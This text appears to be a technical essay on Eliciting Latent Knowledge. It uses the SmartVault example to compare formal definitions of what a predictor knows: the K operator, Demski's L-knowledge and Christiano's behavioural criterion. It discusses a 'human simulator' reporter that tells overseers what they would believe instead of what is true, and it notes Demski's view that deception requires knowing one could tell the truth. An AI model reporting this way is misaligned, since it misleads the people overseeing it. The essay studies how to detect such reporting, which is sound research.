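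*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a different method, which trains a language model to vary its behaviour with the quality of oversight, over a range of qualities. In use, the model should then behave as an ideal evaluator would want. But if nobody in training could follow loop, no label shows what the ideal evaluator would answer after loop, so the data fit both "Yes" and "No". Whether the method works depends on how language models tend to generalise, which has to be tested by experiment.

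### What the interpretation has to contain

The table of guard, loop and idle has a column for the diamond. In an interpreted system, this column is part of the analyst's interpretation, and without it nobody can calculate whether the predictor knows that the diamond is there. The people who run the SmartVault lack this column for complicated actions. If they had it, they could label the training data correctly, and ELK would be much easier or unnecessary.

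K does separate the two reporters once the column is filled in. The human simulator's output is "Yes" after both guard and loop, so in neither run does it count as knowledge that the diamond is there. The direct translator's output always counts as knowledge of whether the diamond is there. But an analyst can make this comparison only if she already knows that the diamond is lost in loop.

The same problem appears when one writes the direct translator down. Let φ be "the diamond is on the pedestal". If the predictor always knows whether φ, the direct translator is the function

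f(s) = the truth value of φ at any point where the predictor's state is s.

To evaluate f at a state, the analyst uses her list of runs to find a point compatible with that state, then uses her interpretation to find the truth value of φ at that point. The one-line definition of f therefore assumes both steps, which a reporter would have to learn.

An example from Christiano and colleagues shows how much the interpretation may contain. It uses John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor represents possible histories of individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. To say whether such an object is at a certain place, the direct translator needs a list of the cell pattern for each object. The analyst of an interpreted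 system needs the same list to specify the points at which "there is such an object here" is true.

If the objects consist of very many cells, the list may be longer than a description of how the objects behave, which is all the human simulator needs. Training that favours simple reporters would then produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues call finding the correspondence between the model's concepts and human ones *ontology identification*, and most of their report is about it. In the definition of K, the correspondence is part of the interpretation, which the analyst has before she starts.

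Sometimes it isn't clear what the correspondence should be. Suppose people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, while the AI system's model has viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma. Christiano and colleagues would like the answer to be yes if a virus spread there, because viruses usually produce the pattern that people call miasma. If someone poisoned the guests, the answer should be no. They leave cases like this aside and concentrate on questions with clear answers.

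Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, and they name this as a limitation. *Natural Latents* (2025) studies when agents with different internal concepts can translate between them, and looks for properties that would guarantee that a concept carries over. As evidence that translation is often possible, it cites people's ability to understand each other and signs that different neural networks largely converge on similar internal representations.

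### Truth under some interpretation

A logician has made a related objection to ELK, and it applies even more strongly to K. In logic, a *model* of a set of sentences consists of some objects and a dictionary that links the words to those objects so that every sentence is true. Training a reporter resembles searching for such a dictionary, where the sentences are the labels people gave and the objects are the parts of the predictor. Many dictionaries may fit the labels. For example, "diamond" could refer to the part that represents eggs, if that made the labels true.

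By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", has a model, an interpretation that makes them all true. A reporter could therefore work out what a person would say and then find a dictionary under which it is true. It would be translating honestly by its own dictionary, but people want truth under the dictionary they intended, which the theorem doesn't pick out.

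In the vault, the predictor is in a different state after each action, so it knows whether φ holds, whichever of the eight patterns of true and false φ has over the three runs. One pattern belongs to "the diamond is there" and another to "a person who saw this would say that the diamond is there". The direct translator's answers follow the first pattern and the human simulator's follow the second. Under K, the predictor knows both, so it knows everything the human simulator reports. The human simulator answers a different question, and this is an error only because of how the word "diamond" is interpreted.

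*What Do Large Language Models Know?* gives a similar example from classification. A network that separates cats from dogs may conform equally well to a rule about pointy and floppy ears and a rule about slitted and round pupils. Correct labels alone don't determine which rule to ascribe to the network.

The same difficulty can affect definitions that look inside the network. *MechELK* (2026) credits a language model with latent knowledge of an answer if, at some layer, a linear readout gives the state for the true answer a higher score than the state for any other answer. Suppose there are only two answers, and let h₁ be the state for the true one and h₂ the state for the false one. Take the readout that multiplies a state h by the difference of the two, r(h) = (h₁ − h₂) · h. Then

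r(h₁) − r(h₂) = (h₁ − h₂) · (h₁ − h₂) = |h₁ − h₂|²,

which is positive whenever the states differ. The readout −r favours the false answer just as reliably. If a researcher may choose a new readout for every question, then almost any transformer, trained or not, has latent knowledge of the answer to every yes-or-no question. The definition becomes demanding only if one readout has to work for many questions, including some that the researcher didn't use to find it. For the vault, that again requires correct answers about actions like loop.

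### Demski's three levels

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, replied to the 2021 report with three levels of knowledge, which differ in how much they count as knowledge. At the most generous level, the predictor knows whatever one can infer from its activity. The analyst needs a probability distribution that covers both this activity and the outside world, and she uses it to calculate a degree of belief in Zamir and Moses's sense, of which K is the strict version. In Demski's example, if the predictor knows how a row of dominoes stands, then at the most generous level the reporter has to know how they will fall.

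At the middle level, knowledge has to be accessible to a computer with limited resources. Someone who owns a book that explains a very fast sorting algorithm knows in a practical sense how to sort fast. Someone who owns an encrypted copy does not. Demski's definition uses a program that reads a record of the predictor's computation and gives two answers: whether it can decide X in this case and, if so, whether X is true. The program must be right in every case in which it claims to be able to decide. The predictor has *L-knowledge* of X in a case if some such program can decide it there and

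K + log T < L.

In this formula, K is the length of the program (not the knowledge operator), T is its running time, and L is the limit the analyst chooses.

A very short program that always answers "true", or one that always answers "false", will be right about any given case. Requiring a program to be right in other cases too excludes both.

L-knowledge excludes most of what K includes. Suppose a million different plans put the predictor in a million different states. φ can be true or false for each plan, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. Under K, the predictor knows whether φ is true whichever pattern φ follows. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of under 1,000 bits, so with L = 1,000, fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of these patterns have a program that decides every case.

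It can also restore the gap between what the predictor knows and what the person who labels the data knows. Suppose the predictor calculates a number that is 1 whenever a recording is feeding the camera. A program of 200 bits might read this number in about a thousand steps, which gives a sum of 210. The labeller has only the list of actions, and a program that works from that list alone has to contain a description of the vault's electronics, which might take 50,000 bits. At L = 1,000 the predictor knows about the recording and the labeller doesn't. At L = 100 neither knows, and at L = 60,000 both may know.

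The formula restricts running time much less than program length. If a GPU performs 10¹³ steps a second, the 30 GPU-years that Weis needed for RSA-896 come to about 10²² steps, which add only 73 to the sum. Any L large enough to allow a reasonably capable program therefore also allows running times that are too long to be practical.

Demski points out other weaknesses. A program could recognise one particular case and answer only then, so L has to be smaller than the length of the shortest such program. A program that is right 95 per cent of the time does not satisfy the definition unless the analyst relaxes it.

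The most demanding level requires the predictor to know what it knows. Demski imagines someone who believes that water consists of tiny demons but whose predictions all agree with ordinary chemistry. A slightly different version of this person could answer questions like a chemist, but the person doesn't realise this. Demski thinks deception requires this level, because a system that deceives people has to know that it could tell them the truth. He had no formal definition of this level.

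| Demski's level | What it requires | Nearest notion from epistemic logic |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The predictor's activity makes the fact probable | K, with probabilities |
| L-knowledge | A short, fast program could read the fact off | Resource-bounded knowledge |
| Knowledge of knowledge | The predictor can itself tell that it could answer | Algorithmic knowledge, with an algorithm that the predictor has |

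K cannot express the demanding level. Whatever a process knows under K, it also knows that it knows, so the last row adds nothing for K.

Demski argues that for safety it is acceptable to count too much as knowledge, because the danger comes from a predictor that knows something people don't. A reporter that also tells people true things the predictor never worked out does no harm. On this argument, it is an advantage that K counts so much as knowledge. By the knowledge of preconditions principle, a reporter that could report everything in K would miss nothing that the vault's actions reliably depend on.

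K credits the predictor, like the language model, with knowing whether any program in its input will ever stop, though no reporter can answer that for every program. L-knowledge avoids such cases because it requires a reporter that can run within the limit. Finding that reporter may still be infeasible, since with L = 1,000 there are about 10³⁰¹ candidate programs. L-knowledge may also be too strict. Demski conjectures that if a system's plans depend on a fact, the system has L-knowledge of it for a fairly low L, but he has not proved this.

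### Behaving differently because of a fact

Paul Christiano replied to Demski with a narrower criterion, close to the one about causes in the 2021 report. Under this criterion, a model knows the value of X when it behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss. Christiano hopes this also limits how complex a reporter has to be. It would need to be no more complex than the part of the predictor that uses the fact, plus some extra complexity for the human's own concepts.

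This criterion rightly treats the labeller and the predictor differently. The labeller has the list of actions, but her answer is the same after guard and loop, so she doesn't know that a recording is playing. The predictor correctly predicts an empty pedestal after idle and a diamond after loop because it takes the recording into account.

By Christiano's criterion, whether the predictor also knows that the diamond is gone depends on what the camera shows later. If the recording stops at dawn and the camera shows the empty pedestal, the predictor has to keep track of the diamond during the night to predict the morning's video, so it knows that the diamond is gone. If the recording never stops, the video is the same wherever the diamond is, and keeping track of it doesn't improve the predictions. The predictor may then know about the recording but not about the diamond. Under K, it knows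 about both in either case.

The second case is awkward for ELK, which aims to reveal events that the camera doesn't show. A reporter that only flags the camera as unreliable would still be useful, since the owner could then reject the plan. *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint and others, describes more cases of this kind. In these cases, the plan contains all the information needed to find the diamond, but with some reasonable predictor designs even the direct translator answers "Yes" regardless of where the diamond is. Under K, such a predictor knows the diamond's location whenever its state retains the plan.

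Applying Christiano's criterion requires showing that the model behaves as it does because of the fact. Li and colleagues could do something similar for Othello-GPT by editing its hidden states and watching its moves, but they knew the rules of Othello. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* sets out a three-part plan for ELK: give a formal account of what an explanation is, find specific explanations for a model's important behaviours, and check whether a particular instance of the behaviour is "because of" a given explanation. Its author has some intuition for why the formal account and the check should be possible, and considers finding the explanations the main technical risk.

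### Assumptions that K avoids

K does remove some difficulties. Friedl and colleagues have to attribute a subjective model of the world to the agent before they can define honesty, and they note that philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs. Using K doesn't require settling this question, but K also can't express that a predictor is mistaken. If the thief has learned to open the locks and the predictor still expects guard to work, an honest reporter by their definition would say that the diamond is safe, whereas under K the predictor doesn't know that it is.

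K also doesn't require the predictor to store anything like a sentence about the diamond, and it assumes nothing about how training shapes the predictor. Christiano and colleagues test their proposals on an imaginary predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, although they expect real models to be messier. They want a method that works however training turns out.

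K already holds for every predictor, so it can be used to show that some reporters cannot exist. If the predictor is in the same state after guard as after loop, no reporter that reads only this state can give the right answer after both, whatever its training data and however long it runs. An engineer can establish that the states are identical without understanding them, but she has to know that the diamond's fate differs between the two runs. She can then change what the predictor receives or retains, for example by adding a scale under the pedestal, instead of trying to train a better reporter.
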